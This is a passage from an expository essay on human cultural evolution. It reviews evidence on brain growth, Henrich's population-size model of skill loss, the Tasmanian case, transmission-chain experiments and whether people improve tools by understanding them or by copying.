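The children mostly copied the adults, and sometimes lost stickers by doing so. Those who were better at understanding other minds copied fewer of the adult's pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice. This is some evidence that children use their understanding of other minds to learn before they use it to compete. But the adults' game also showed the children how to play, which encourages copying. The behaviour of modern preschoolers is also only indirect evidence of what selection favoured in their ancestors.

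### Two species of orangutan

Orangutans on Sumatra live closer together than those on Borneo and tolerate company better, so their young have more chances to learn from others. The two species separated roughly a million years ago, so if social learning selects for general ability, Sumatran orangutans should by now be better at solving problems, even when alone.

Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans in nine European zoos. All were born in zoos and raised by their mothers. They faced up to seven problems, such as using a tool to extract honey. After allowing for age, sex and several other differences, the researchers found that the odds of a Sumatran solving a task were more than six times those of a Bornean. If half the Borneans could solve a task, about 86% of Sumatrans would be able to.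 The estimate is rough, with a margin of error that runs from less than twice the odds to about thirty times.

Sumatran and Bornean orangutans have broadly similar brain sizes, so comparing them can't show that culture enlarges brains. The comparison tests an earlier step in the cultural account, and the result matches the account's prediction. Sumatrans were also more cautious with new food, handled objects less roughly and repeated fewer mistakes, so patience may explain part of their success. That patience could have evolved for some other reason, such as the presence of tigers, which live on Sumatra but not Borneo. With only two species to compare, any lasting difference between the islands could be the cause.

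### Brains and difficult tools

Markov and Markov put brain volume at 400 to 500 cubic centimetres in the australopiths, early relatives of ours who walked upright, and at 1,300 to 1,500 in Neanderthals and early modern humans. Most of that growth happened in the last two million years, and it had stopped by roughly 200,000 years ago.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools, to find out when the tools became too complex to reinvent. They compared the counts with a baseline for what toolmakers can manage without cumulative culture, based on the tools of other primates, the efforts of inexperienced people and stone flaked at random. According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), tools took one to six steps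 until 1.8 million years ago, which was within the baseline. From then until 600,000 years ago they took four to seven, at most slightly above it. After that they took five to 18.

Much of the brain's growth came before 600,000 years ago. *Homo erectus* skulls from before then commonly held 800 to 1,000 cubic centimetres, about twice as much as an australopith's. If the tools are a fair guide, know-how that no one could reinvent alone appeared too late to cause that doubling.

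This sequence seems to favour the brain-first view, but the cultural model also allows for it. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, brains can grow first among individuals who learn on their own, and copying becomes the main way of learning once there is enough to copy. This version of the cultural account explains the later growth, but something else must explain the earlier growth.

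Simple culture may also have provided enough energy for large brains before complex culture made them useful. Key describes how the gut shrank around 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, while teeth became smaller and brains larger, which suggests a richer diet. Cutting up food with stone flakes, and later cooking it, could have helped supply the extra energy. Even techniques that were easy to invent could have had this effect if enough individuals used them. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African record of early stone tools long enough to suggest that the skill was lost. Either an unbroken tradition or frequent reinvention would leave such a record.

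The dates for difficult know-how are also probably too late, because wooden tools usually rot and a complicated method of preparing a poisonous root leaves no trace in stone tools. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, but Key estimates statistically that the first ones were made about 3.9 million years ago. Even a perfect record would not resolve what Key calls circular causality. If brains and culture each promoted the other, the one that first left visible traces need not have started the process.

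### Have brains changed since?

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues looked for changes in the trend of brain size across 985 fossil and modern skulls. They found that growth sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink within the last 3,000 years. They argued that people in large societies could rely on knowledge held by others and so needed less brain of their own, and compared these societies to ant colonies, whose members divide up the work.

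Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the skulls and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and few came from the period when the decline should have begun. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk and that the open questions were when and why. The timing matters to their theory because a decline that began long before large societies could not have been caused by living in them. Smaller bodies might explain some of the decline, and so might simpler skills, which led to smaller brains in Markov and Markov's simulation.

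In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Akbari, Barton and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the last 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 living people. Gene variants associated today with higher intelligence-test scores, more schooling and higher household income became more common over that period, apparently through natural selection. Selection on mental traits may therefore have continued long after skulls stopped growing. But the study covers only one part of the world, and the associations come from modern industrial societies, so nobody knows how the same variants affected Bronze Age farmers.

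Key reports that too little DNA survives from the period when brains were expanding to reveal how genes and culture affected each other. Pinker proposed testing his account by looking for signs of selection on genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour. But the cultural account predicts selection on many of the same genes, because learning from others depends on all three traits. Even a much fuller genetic record might not be enough to distinguish the two accounts.

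## How can a group know more than any of its members?

In the cultural account of brain growth, large groups give their members more to learn, which makes a bigger brain worth having. Researchers can test the first part of that claim on living people, whose brains differ little between societies. If it is correct, one society could have much better technology than another only because more of its people learn from each other.

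The simplest way for a group to know more than any of its members is to divide the knowledge among them, as the BaYaka do with their medicinal plants. Groups can also preserve skills for centuries that no member could have worked out alone. This is harder to explain, because a pupil usually ends up a little worse than the teacher, and small losses in every generation should eventually destroy the skill.

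### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, showed how a large population can make up for skill lost in copying. Suppose everyone in a generation tries to learn net-making from the best net-maker. Most do worse than the master, but occasionally someone does better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. With enough learners, the best of them will usually match or surpass the master, and the next generation will copy that person.

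The model needs only three numbers. *N* is the number of learners, α (alpha) is how far the most common result falls short of the master's skill, and β (beta) is how widely the results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. On such a curve, the best of *N* learners lands on average β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. The peak itself is α below the master. Each generation's average also sits at a fixed distance below the master it copied, so the average moves up or down by as much as the best learner does:

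change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Henrich derives this from the Price equation, a general equation for evolutionary change, which splits the change in an average into the gain from choosing whom to copy and the loss from copying badly. Here the gain is β ln *N*, the gap between the average person and the best one, and the loss is α − 0.577β.

Skill holds steady when gain and loss are equal, which happens at

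critical *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α = 7 and β = 1, in arbitrary units of skill, the exponent is 6.423 and the critical number of learners is e^6.423, or about 616. Any one learner has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of outdoing the master, but the best of 616 will equal the master on average. With fewer learners, the skill declines. For a harder skill, with α = 8, the critical number is about 1,674.

| Learners | Change per generation, easier skill (α = 7) | Change per generation, harder skill (α = 8) |
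|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | +0.9 |

In the model, if a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, people keep getting better at the easier skill but slowly lose the harder one, so a shrinking society doesn't necessarily decline in everything.

Variation helps because learners can produce a new master only if they make different mistakes. Halving α or doubling β would cut the critical number in the example from 616 to about 19. Extra people help much less, because the model uses the logarithm of *N*. Doubling the population adds only 0.69β to the change per generation, whether it grows from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

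### What the model takes for granted

Everyone in the model can identify the most skilled person, the master, and learn from them. Henrich defends this as a cautious assumption, because skills would decline even faster if people chose worse teachers. In another version, only a fraction *p* of learning comes from the master and the rest comes from parents. This multiplies the whole formula by *p*, so skills change more slowly but the critical number stays the same. However, the calculation assumes that children who learn from their parents match them on average. If they fall short, the population needs more learners, since fewer of them are in a good position to replace the master.

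The precise shape of the curve matters less. Henrich got a similar pattern with a different distribution, and Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that the model's results largely held under different assumptions. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) were much more critical in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They point out that the effect of population size disappears if people copy only their parents or only the most common behaviour. If people copy at random, the effect appears only within a certain range of population sizes. They cite studies of small societies in which people learn mostly from their parents.

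Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people in these societies usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone noticeably better. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, yet young men learn hunting from great elephant hunters. The Aka have also recently adopted the crossbow, which they couldn't have done if they learned only from their parents. This is a good answer to the claim that people copy only their parents, but it doesn't show that they find the best teacher often enough for the formula to give realistic numbers.

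Another difficulty is that α and β never change, which, taken literally, means a skill would improve or decline forever. Henrich supposes instead that a declining population falls back on simpler techniques, which have a smaller α. Vaesen and colleagues respond by imagining a village whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of the 100 they used to. The villagers could practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch, all without giving up nets. Henrich and colleagues reply that some tools fail completely when one part goes wrong. A bow, for example, is useless without a good string. Both replies are plausible, and which one applies probably depends on the tool.

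The model also assumes that most people can't improve on a difficult technique by thinking about it, which leaves open how well people understand what they copy.

### Why accurate copying matters so much

Small gains in teaching accuracy can make a skill last much longer. Suppose one person in each generation teaches one other, and each attempt passes on either the whole skill or none of it. If the chance of success is *p*, the skill lasts on average 1/(1 − *p*) generations, counting the inventor's. At 90% accuracy it lasts 10 generations, at 95% 20, and at 99% 100. Going from 90% to 95% halves the chance of failure, so the skill lasts twice as long on average.

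A skill that lasts longer also gives people more chances to improve it or combine it with something else. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) modeled accurate copying and several kinds of innovation, and found that accurate copying had the greatest influence on whether culture accumulated. In their model, progress depended more on combining existing traits than on modifying them or inventing new ones.

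Having several pupils can make up for inaccurate copying. If a teacher has three pupils who each have a 90% chance of learning the skill, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. A large population can therefore preserve a skill despite poor teaching, and a small one can do so by teaching well. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, teaching and breaking a task into simpler steps among what makes copying more accurate. It also reports that people teach more deliberately in societies with more complex culture. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach mainly by letting children watch, while compulsory schooling came with the Industrial Revolution.

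### Small societies in the laboratory

Experimenters can control how many people a learner can copy, which nobody can do in real societies. In 2014, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues ran transmission chains, experiments in which each generation of participants passes what it learned to the next. Learners could copy either one person or five from the previous generation. Those with five were told how well each had done and could choose whom to study. In the final generation of an image-editing task, the worst performer with five people to copy did better than the best performer with one. Having five people to copy also helped learners retain the skill of tying a set of knots.

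Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) varied group size from two players to sixteen. Players in a computer game saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if they made it well. They could then see the scores of others in their group and choose one person's work to copy. Larger groups made better tools. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely to give up the fishing net for good, the kind of loss the model predicts.

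In both experiments, people could ignore bad examples. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues removed that option in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). They asked 543 students to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. Each student had five minutes to build the plane and three throws, and only the longest throw counted. The next generation then studied each of the previous generation's planes, along with its distance, for a minute and a half. For comparison, 31 students worked alone and each built eight planes in a row.

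| What each builder studied | Number of chains | Change in distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Own previous plane | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two people's planes | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four people's planes | 8 | −0.23 m |

The students who saw more planes had better examples available, as Henrich's model requires. Students in every condition copied the longest-flying planes more closely than the others, but those who saw more planes copied all of them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs were too many to keep in mind. The larger groups' planes also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy. In Henrich's model, α seems to have increased with *N*.

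These results limit Henrich's claim more than they contradict it. An apprentice can usually watch one good net-maker and ignore three bad ones, so the earlier experiments are closer to how people learn a craft. But real learners don't see a score beside each teacher's name, and sorting good advice from bad takes effort. Paper planes may also be a poor test of cumulative culture, because the students working alone improved as much as any chain, though each had eight attempts and everyone else had one.

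None of these groups was nearly as large as the groups of hundreds or thousands in Henrich's examples. The experiments are good evidence that having more people to learn from *can* cause skills to improve or survive, but they don't show how important this was in history.

### Why some separation can help

Having more people to learn from can help a group, but constant contact between everyone can make people too alike. Suppose everyone on an island can see that the best way to fish is with nets from the shore. They all copy it, and nobody keeps working on the first clumsy boats. If the island instead has two villages that rarely meet, one may perfect its nets while the other perfects its boats. When they do meet, someone can cast a good net from a good boat, which neither village would have managed by itself.

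*Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate populations that develop their own inventions. Migrants then bring these inventions together, which produces further ones. Derex and Boyd found the same advantage in a 2016 experiment, in which partially connected groups accumulated more than fully connected ones. Henrich's formula can't capture this effect because it follows one skill on a single scale, so it has no separate inventions to combine.

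Separating groups helps only while they are exploring different things and are large enough to preserve what they find. If there is only one good way to improve, separation just slows people down. If contact becomes too rare, each group has only its own small pool of teachers and may begin to lose skills. The best amount of contact therefore depends on the problem, and neither the model nor the experiment gives a figure for real societies.

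### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed his model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also vanished from the archaeological record, while stone tools became finer. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had no fish hooks, nets or spear-throwers. They wore wallaby skins over their shoulders, while people in southern Australia wore fitted possum-skin cloaks.

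About 4,000 people lived on the island at that time. Henrich leaves out children and halves the number of adults because men and women did different work, which gives roughly 1,000 people learning any one skill. He proposes that isolation reduced the pool of learners below the critical number for the hardest skills. He argues that climate alone is a poor explanation because the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the colder southern tip of South America, had bows, nets, sewn clothing and barbed spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and still had contact with groups to the north.

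Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, dispute nearly all of this. The only tools Tasmanians are definitely known to have given up are bone points, which are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end to a point. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If there were enough people to preserve canoe-building, there should have been enough to preserve bone points. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, and some historical records describe Tasmanians eating fish.

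Henrich also wrote that mainland peoples had hundreds of tools that the Tasmanians lacked. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues reply with counts for the four Aboriginal populations whose toolkits researchers have measured:

| Population | Tools | Tool parts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |
| Groote Eylandt | 15 | 34 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 14 |
| Tiwi | 10 | 16 |

The two sides are probably counting different things, since Henrich's list includes string bags and drinking bowls as well as hunting equipment. The number of parts fits his theory better than the number of tools does. The Tasmanians and the Tiwi had by far the simplest equipment, and the Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia and, according to Henrich, had little contact with the mainland. But four populations are too few to separate the effect of isolation from the effects of other differences between them.

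Henrich and colleagues answer that the bone points belonged to a larger set of skills, and Henrich suggested in his original paper that people used some bone tools to make warm clothing. If so, the important loss was tailoring, which leaves little trace. Or people may have stopped needing the clothing, and then the points. The canoe objection is serious because the model predicts that the hardest skills will be lost first. Tasmania illustrates how Henrich's process might work but is weak evidence that it happened there.

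Other cases of loss are clearer. The first people to reach the Torres Islands, a remote group in the Pacific, must have come in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only flimsy bamboo rafts. Tongan women lost a weaving technique after European contact and later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum piece. These cases confirm that people can lose valuable skills, but we don't know that a shortage of learners caused either loss.

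### Farmers, fishers and foragers

Kline and Boyd (2010) studied the fishing equipment of ten farming and fishing peoples in Oceania, where the sea separates populations more clearly than land does. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts on average. This remained true after allowing for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each people.

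*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) extended the test to 40 farming and herding peoples around the world. Population size accounted for 27% of the differences in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the differences in the number of tool parts, with all three measured on logarithmic scales. Rainfall and temperature, used to estimate the risk of food shortages, made no significant difference. Collard is also one of the theory's main critics, so he is unlikely to have chosen the data to support it.

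Studies of hunter-gatherers have usually found no such link with population size. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only the two studies of food producers just described supported population size, and the other six were of hunter-gatherers. One of the six covered 85 groups in western North America and found that their technology varied with environmental risk but not with population size. People seem to make more specialised tools where a failed hunt is more dangerous.

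Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six studies used overlapping data and that the studies measured the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who exchanges knowledge, but the studies counted the members of named groups, many of which traded and intermarried. One dataset treated nine groups of Shoshone as separate populations, and several of the Californian groups shared a shell currency. Some of the counts were also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared the estimates for 15 Californian groups with an older survey, and only one matched. One group had 360 people in the first source and 3,900 in the other. Errors this large could easily hide a real relationship.

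Collard, Vaesen and colleagues reply that the estimates for farmers came from similar sources and still showed an effect. That is a fair point about the quality of the estimates, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about contact, because many of the farming peoples were large, distinct nations or lived on islands. The objection also creates a problem for Henrich's side, because if the relevant population includes everyone who exchanges knowledge, and nobody can count them, the hunter-gatherer studies can't support the theory either.

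Collard, Ruttle and colleagues suggest other reasons for the contrast. Foragers may share information more freely, which would make up for small numbers. Or population size may start to matter only in groups larger than about 12,000, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier comparison. But that threshold would be far above the few hundred or few thousand people in Henrich's examples.

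### Is population size the cause?

Even among farmers, population and tools could be correlated because better tools produce more food, which supports more people. A larger society can also sustain full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get better through practice. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the supportive studies accounted for such specialists. If specialists explain the correlation, large populations would still have better tools, but not because they were more likely to contain an exceptional learner.

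Henrich and colleagues see specialisation as part of cultural evolution and think it makes little sense to treat it as a rival explanation. They also argue that specialists still need enough successors. In the ancient Levant, a few potters who worked only for the elite used a fast wheel technique. The technique disappeared twice, each time when social and economic upheavals hit the elite. It lasted only once many more potters had learned it. The case suggests that the number of people who practise a skill can matter more than the size of the society around them.

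The answer also depends on what counts as complex. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size mattered much less in the models when they defined complexity by how closely an object's parts depend on each other. For example, changing the wood of a bow may require a new string and new arrows, whereas people can improve a harpoon with many independent parts one part at a time.

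Having more people to learn from has therefore been shown to improve skills in some laboratory tasks, and it probably does so among farming peoples. It is a much less secure explanation for particular events in prehistory. Another influential model linked the spread of art and advanced tools to population growth, but Vaesen and colleagues cite later genetic estimates that Europe's population was at a low point when these appeared there. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a skill is more likely to survive and improve when many people can learn it accurately from someone good at it. Population size contributes to that, but so do teaching, travel and trade. A small society with plenty of all three may do better than a large one whose members rarely meet.

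## Do people improve tools by understanding or by copying?

In Henrich's model of how skills survive, learners copy the best net-maker they can find and seldom improve a difficult technique by thinking about it. Pinker gives much more weight to people figuring out how things work. On both accounts, tools should improve over generations, but only Pinker's gives a reason to expect the toolmakers' understanding to improve too. Between 2019 and 2024, three teams published tests of this using almost the same apparatus, a wheel that rolls down a track.

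### The wheel at Lille

Derex, Boyd and two colleagues ran the first version with students in Lille, France, and published it in 2019. The wheel had four spokes, and the weight on each could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The students had to find the arrangement that got the wheel down a one-metre slope fastest.

Two principles determine the wheel's speed. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to spin, just as a skater spins faster with arms pulled in. A wheel with more weight at the top and on the downhill side starts off balance, which gives it an early push. Moving weights outward for a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

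The 140 students worked in 28 chains of five, with five tries each. Everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster, or said there would be no difference. Five pairs tested the first principle and five the second.

In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements and speeds, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. This cut the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25, close to the best possible time of about 23. Scores for understanding barely changed, from 4.6 out of ten in the first generation to 4.5 in the fifth. Random guessing would give 3.3.

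Students in the other 14 chains also wrote a short theory for the next person, but this didn't make the wheels improve faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, and 18 received one that covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about keeping weights near the axle mostly built balanced wheels. They did better on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the other, probably because they never saw what an unbalanced wheel could do.

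The experiment is good evidence that a device can improve while its users' measured understanding does not. It is much weaker evidence that understanding contributed nothing, because the students had some from the start, scoring above chance and concentrating on arrangements likely to work. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd say they never claimed that reasoning plays no role, only that technology can improve without understanding improving.

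### Why two later teams got different answers

A team in Lyon led by the psychologist François Osiurak suspected a fault in the test. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, "no difference" was always the wrong answer. Students who expected each of the three answers to be correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, losing about three of the ten points whatever they knew. The team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In the results, published in 2021, the wheels again got faster over the generations, but this time understanding rose too.

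In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) describe a third version, with 90 people in 18 chains at the University of Gothenburg. They kept the ten pairs from Lille but removed the "no difference" answer, and they scored each participant's written theory from 0 to 4 for how well it covered the two principles. Some participants had to explain their reasoning aloud, and others passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two, but neither change clearly affected the results.

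| | Lille (2019) | Lyon (2021) | Gothenburg (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding | 10 pairs of wheels | Two tests of 24 questions | 10 pairs of wheels, plus marks for theories |
| "No difference" as an answer | Yes | No | No |
| Money for faster wheels | Yes | No | No |
| Wheel speed | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Understanding | Flat | Rose | Rose slightly on the pairs, clearly in the theories |

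Since the wheels got faster in all three cities, the disagreement comes mostly from how each team measured understanding. The "no difference" answer probably lowered the Lille scores and may have hidden part of a rise. But it can't fully explain the disagreement, because scores on the same ten pairs still rose only slightly when the Gothenburg team removed it. The new questions in Lyon probably mattered more, since ten questions are too few to detect a small gain reliably and 24 give a finer measure.

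The Gothenburg theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, then got worse in the fifth, which Högberg and colleagues left out of that calculation. They suggest that the last participants lost motivation because they knew nobody would read what they wrote. People with better theories tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the pairs were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. The researchers conclude that the pairs test the wrong skill, since participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them. That criticism is fair, but better marks for theories may partly reflect good copying, since someone who inherits a good theory can repeat it.

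Högberg and colleagues argue that social learning and causal reasoning cannot be separated. In all three experiments, newcomers' first wheels were often slightly slower than the ones they inherited, which suggests that people explored for themselves before settling on a design. Deciding whether to trust a predecessor also takes some reasoning. The results show that people used both abilities in this task, but they don't prove that the two are always inseparable. The setting was also far from ordinary toolmaking. Participants moved the weights with sliders on a computer, and many didn't notice at first that a real wheel stood in front of them.

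### The case for technical reasoning

The Lyon experiment grew out of a larger theory. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that technological culture depends on *technical reasoning*, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. Much of this thinking happens without words, as when someone sees that a thin branch won't bear a heavy load. On this view, learners work out what each step of a technique is for rather than copying it blindly, so they can fill in steps they missed and correct a teacher's mistakes. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* calls this reconstruction and proposes that it leads different people towards the same good design.

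If the theory is right, people should be able to improve a tool after seeing only the finished object. Zwirner and Thornton (2015) tested this in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*. They gave people five minutes and a choice of 13 everyday materials to make a basket that would carry as much rice as possible. Ten people worked alone and made six baskets each. Another 180 worked in chains of six, where they could examine earlier baskets, watch someone build one, or get spoken advice from a previous builder.

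Baskets improved by similar amounts in all four conditions, even when people had no demonstration and only saw finished baskets and heard how much rice each had carried. These people copied less faithfully than the others and changed materials more often when the previous basket had done badly, which looks more like problem-solving than blind imitation. Teaching did make baskets sturdier. Excluding the first basket in each set, 1 in 50 broke in the teaching chains, compared with 10 in 50 when people watched a builder, 14 in 50 when they saw only finished baskets and 15 in 50 when they worked alone.

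This is fairly strong evidence that people can improve a simple object without seeing how anyone made it. But people working alone improved as much as the chains did, so the task required only knowledge that one person could discover in half an hour. That makes it a poor guide to how people improve objects such as kayaks.

Brain scans provide less direct support. In *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) scanned people's brains while they watched videos. Some videos showed a person making a tool, some showed the maker also pointing out important parts, and some showed only the tool at three stages of completion. An area on the left side of the brain that earlier studies had linked to technical reasoning was more active when people watched a maker or a teacher than when they watched someone merely move objects.

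The theory predicted the same activity when people saw only the stages of the tool, but the researchers did not find it. They suspect that a few seconds of video, with nothing to handle or take apart, gave viewers too little chance to work out how the tool was made. That may be right, but the missing result is awkward for the theory, because viewers in this condition had no maker to follow and most needed to reason. The scans show that people use this area when they watch toolmaking, but Bluet and colleagues leave to future research whether its activity improves understanding.

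Derex and Boyd accept that people reason in complex ways but think these experiments exaggerate how far reasoning alone can take them. In a laboratory, people can study a simple object undisturbed and learn most of what they need to know from it. Someone in the Arctic with a pile of driftwood and sealskins would find it much harder to work out how to build a kayak. A person who succeeded would still need warm clothes and harpoons, and nobody has time to rediscover them all. Derex and Boyd add that toddlers identify causes more easily when they see a person produce an effect than when it just happens, so living among other people may itself improve reasoning.

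### Techniques that people cannot explain

A practice is *causally opaque* when the people who follow it can't see why its steps work. Henrich's best-known example is the preparation of manioc, a root that can be poisonous unless processed properly. Cooks follow a long procedure without knowing the reason for several of its steps. The harm from badly prepared manioc can build up slowly, so a cook who dropped a step that seemed pointless might notice nothing wrong for a long time. Here, faithful copying is safer than reasoning from what one can see.

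*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding matters when conditions change. If the usual material runs out, or an old tool has to do a new job, someone who knows only the steps has little idea which ones they can change. Copying may therefore preserve a technique well enough in a stable environment but be a poor way to adapt it to a new one.

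The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows, so researchers can test outside the laboratory whether people understand the tools they make. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys begin imitating bow-making at about three. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Harris, Boyd and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot, such as whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the inside of the bow.

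The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Older men did no better than younger ones, and the researchers found no group of experts who knew much more than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to reflect custom rather than an attempt to get the best performance. People can therefore pass down a powerful and versatile weapon while understanding only part of how it works.

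Boyd goes further, saying that complex technology can *evolve* with only partial understanding. The interviews support this less directly, because the people interviewed had inherited a finished design, and their answers can't show what its inventors knew. They also had to answer in words, though much technical reasoning is thought to be wordless. A maker may feel that a bow is wrong in his hands without being able to predict what a change would do. Harris himself says that the two accounts are compatible and that makers understood some features better than others.

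In *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018) take the opposite approach and infer ancient people's thinking from their weapons. They distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and analyse the thinking required for weapons ranging from stabbing spears to bows and poisoned arrows. The Hadza results are a reason for caution about this method, since a sophisticated weapon doesn't prove that everyone who made it understood how it worked.

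Someone who reasons about causes can learn from a bad design what to avoid. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, had people design arrowheads on a computer for a score of up to 1,000. In the first round with examples, people who saw designs better than their own averaged 822. Those who saw only worse designs averaged 638, hardly more than the 626 of people working alone, although they studied the examples for as long as the first group. In a simulation of the next round, a simple program that changed its design in the opposite direction from the failures beat programs that learned alone, but people didn't manage this. Random noise in the scores may have made failures harder to interpret, but the result suggests that people are better at copying success than at working out why something failed.

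### The explorers who starved

Franklin's expedition is one of several such stories in Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to a review of the book in Slate Star Codex Abridged (2019), the European explorers in these stories were stranded in unfamiliar places and usually starved, even where food was plentiful.

An Australian case illustrates causal opacity. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had learned from the Yandruwandha that a fern called nardoo was edible, but they ate a lot of it and still wasted away. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha way of preparing it probably removed much of the danger. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha until rescuers came.

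Like Franklin's men, Burke and Wills could not find a substitute for local knowledge in the time they had. King's survival and Amundsen's success show how quickly local people could provide what newcomers lacked. But Henrich chose these cases to make a point, and they are not a fair sample of people who got stranded. Other difficulties contributed to the deaths. Franklin's party, for example, had to feed more than a hundred men in a place where the Inuit usually lived in much smaller groups.

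The Australian case, like Franklin's, doesn't show how the local knowledge first arose. The ancestors of the Yandruwandha had many generations to notice what worked, so the explorers' failure to find a technique in a few months isn't evidence that nobody ever reasoned it out.

### Refining a design and inventing a new one

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, offers a way to reconcile much of this evidence by separating the refinement of an existing design from the use of a new physical effect. The bicycle's history includes both. Early riders pushed along the ground with their feet. Pedals on the front wheel then used leverage to drive the machine, and makers built larger front wheels to go faster, until bicycles became dangerously unstable. The chain drive removed that limit by letting a small wheel turn quickly.

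People may need little understanding of a tool to refine it. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin's ancestors changed from circles to *f* shapes, which doubled how efficiently the air inside resonated. Derex reports that the pace of change is consistent with makers copying instruments imperfectly and people keeping the more powerful ones, though some makers may have experimented on purpose.

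Using a new effect is harder to explain in this way, because many effects bring no reward by themselves. A bent stick stores energy, but it is useless for hunting until someone adds a string and an arrow. A person has to see what the effect could be used for and spend time on it before it brings any reward. Derex, who led the original wheel experiment, thinks this probably requires causal reasoning and the ability to pursue a distant goal. He thereby concedes a good deal to Osiurak and Reynaud.

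It also limits what we can conclude from any of the wheel experiments. The participants were refining a wheel that someone else had invented. All 20,736 arrangements were available from the start, so a complete beginner could have found the best one by luck.

An earlier experiment came closer to invention. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared people with simple learning programs in a computer task. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, players had to make tools that made other tools to build virtual totem poles. Reasoning was important for innovation, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Even here, the researchers had decided in advance which combinations would work, so the players were discovering possibilities the researchers had built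 in.

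## What does a century of rising IQ scores show?

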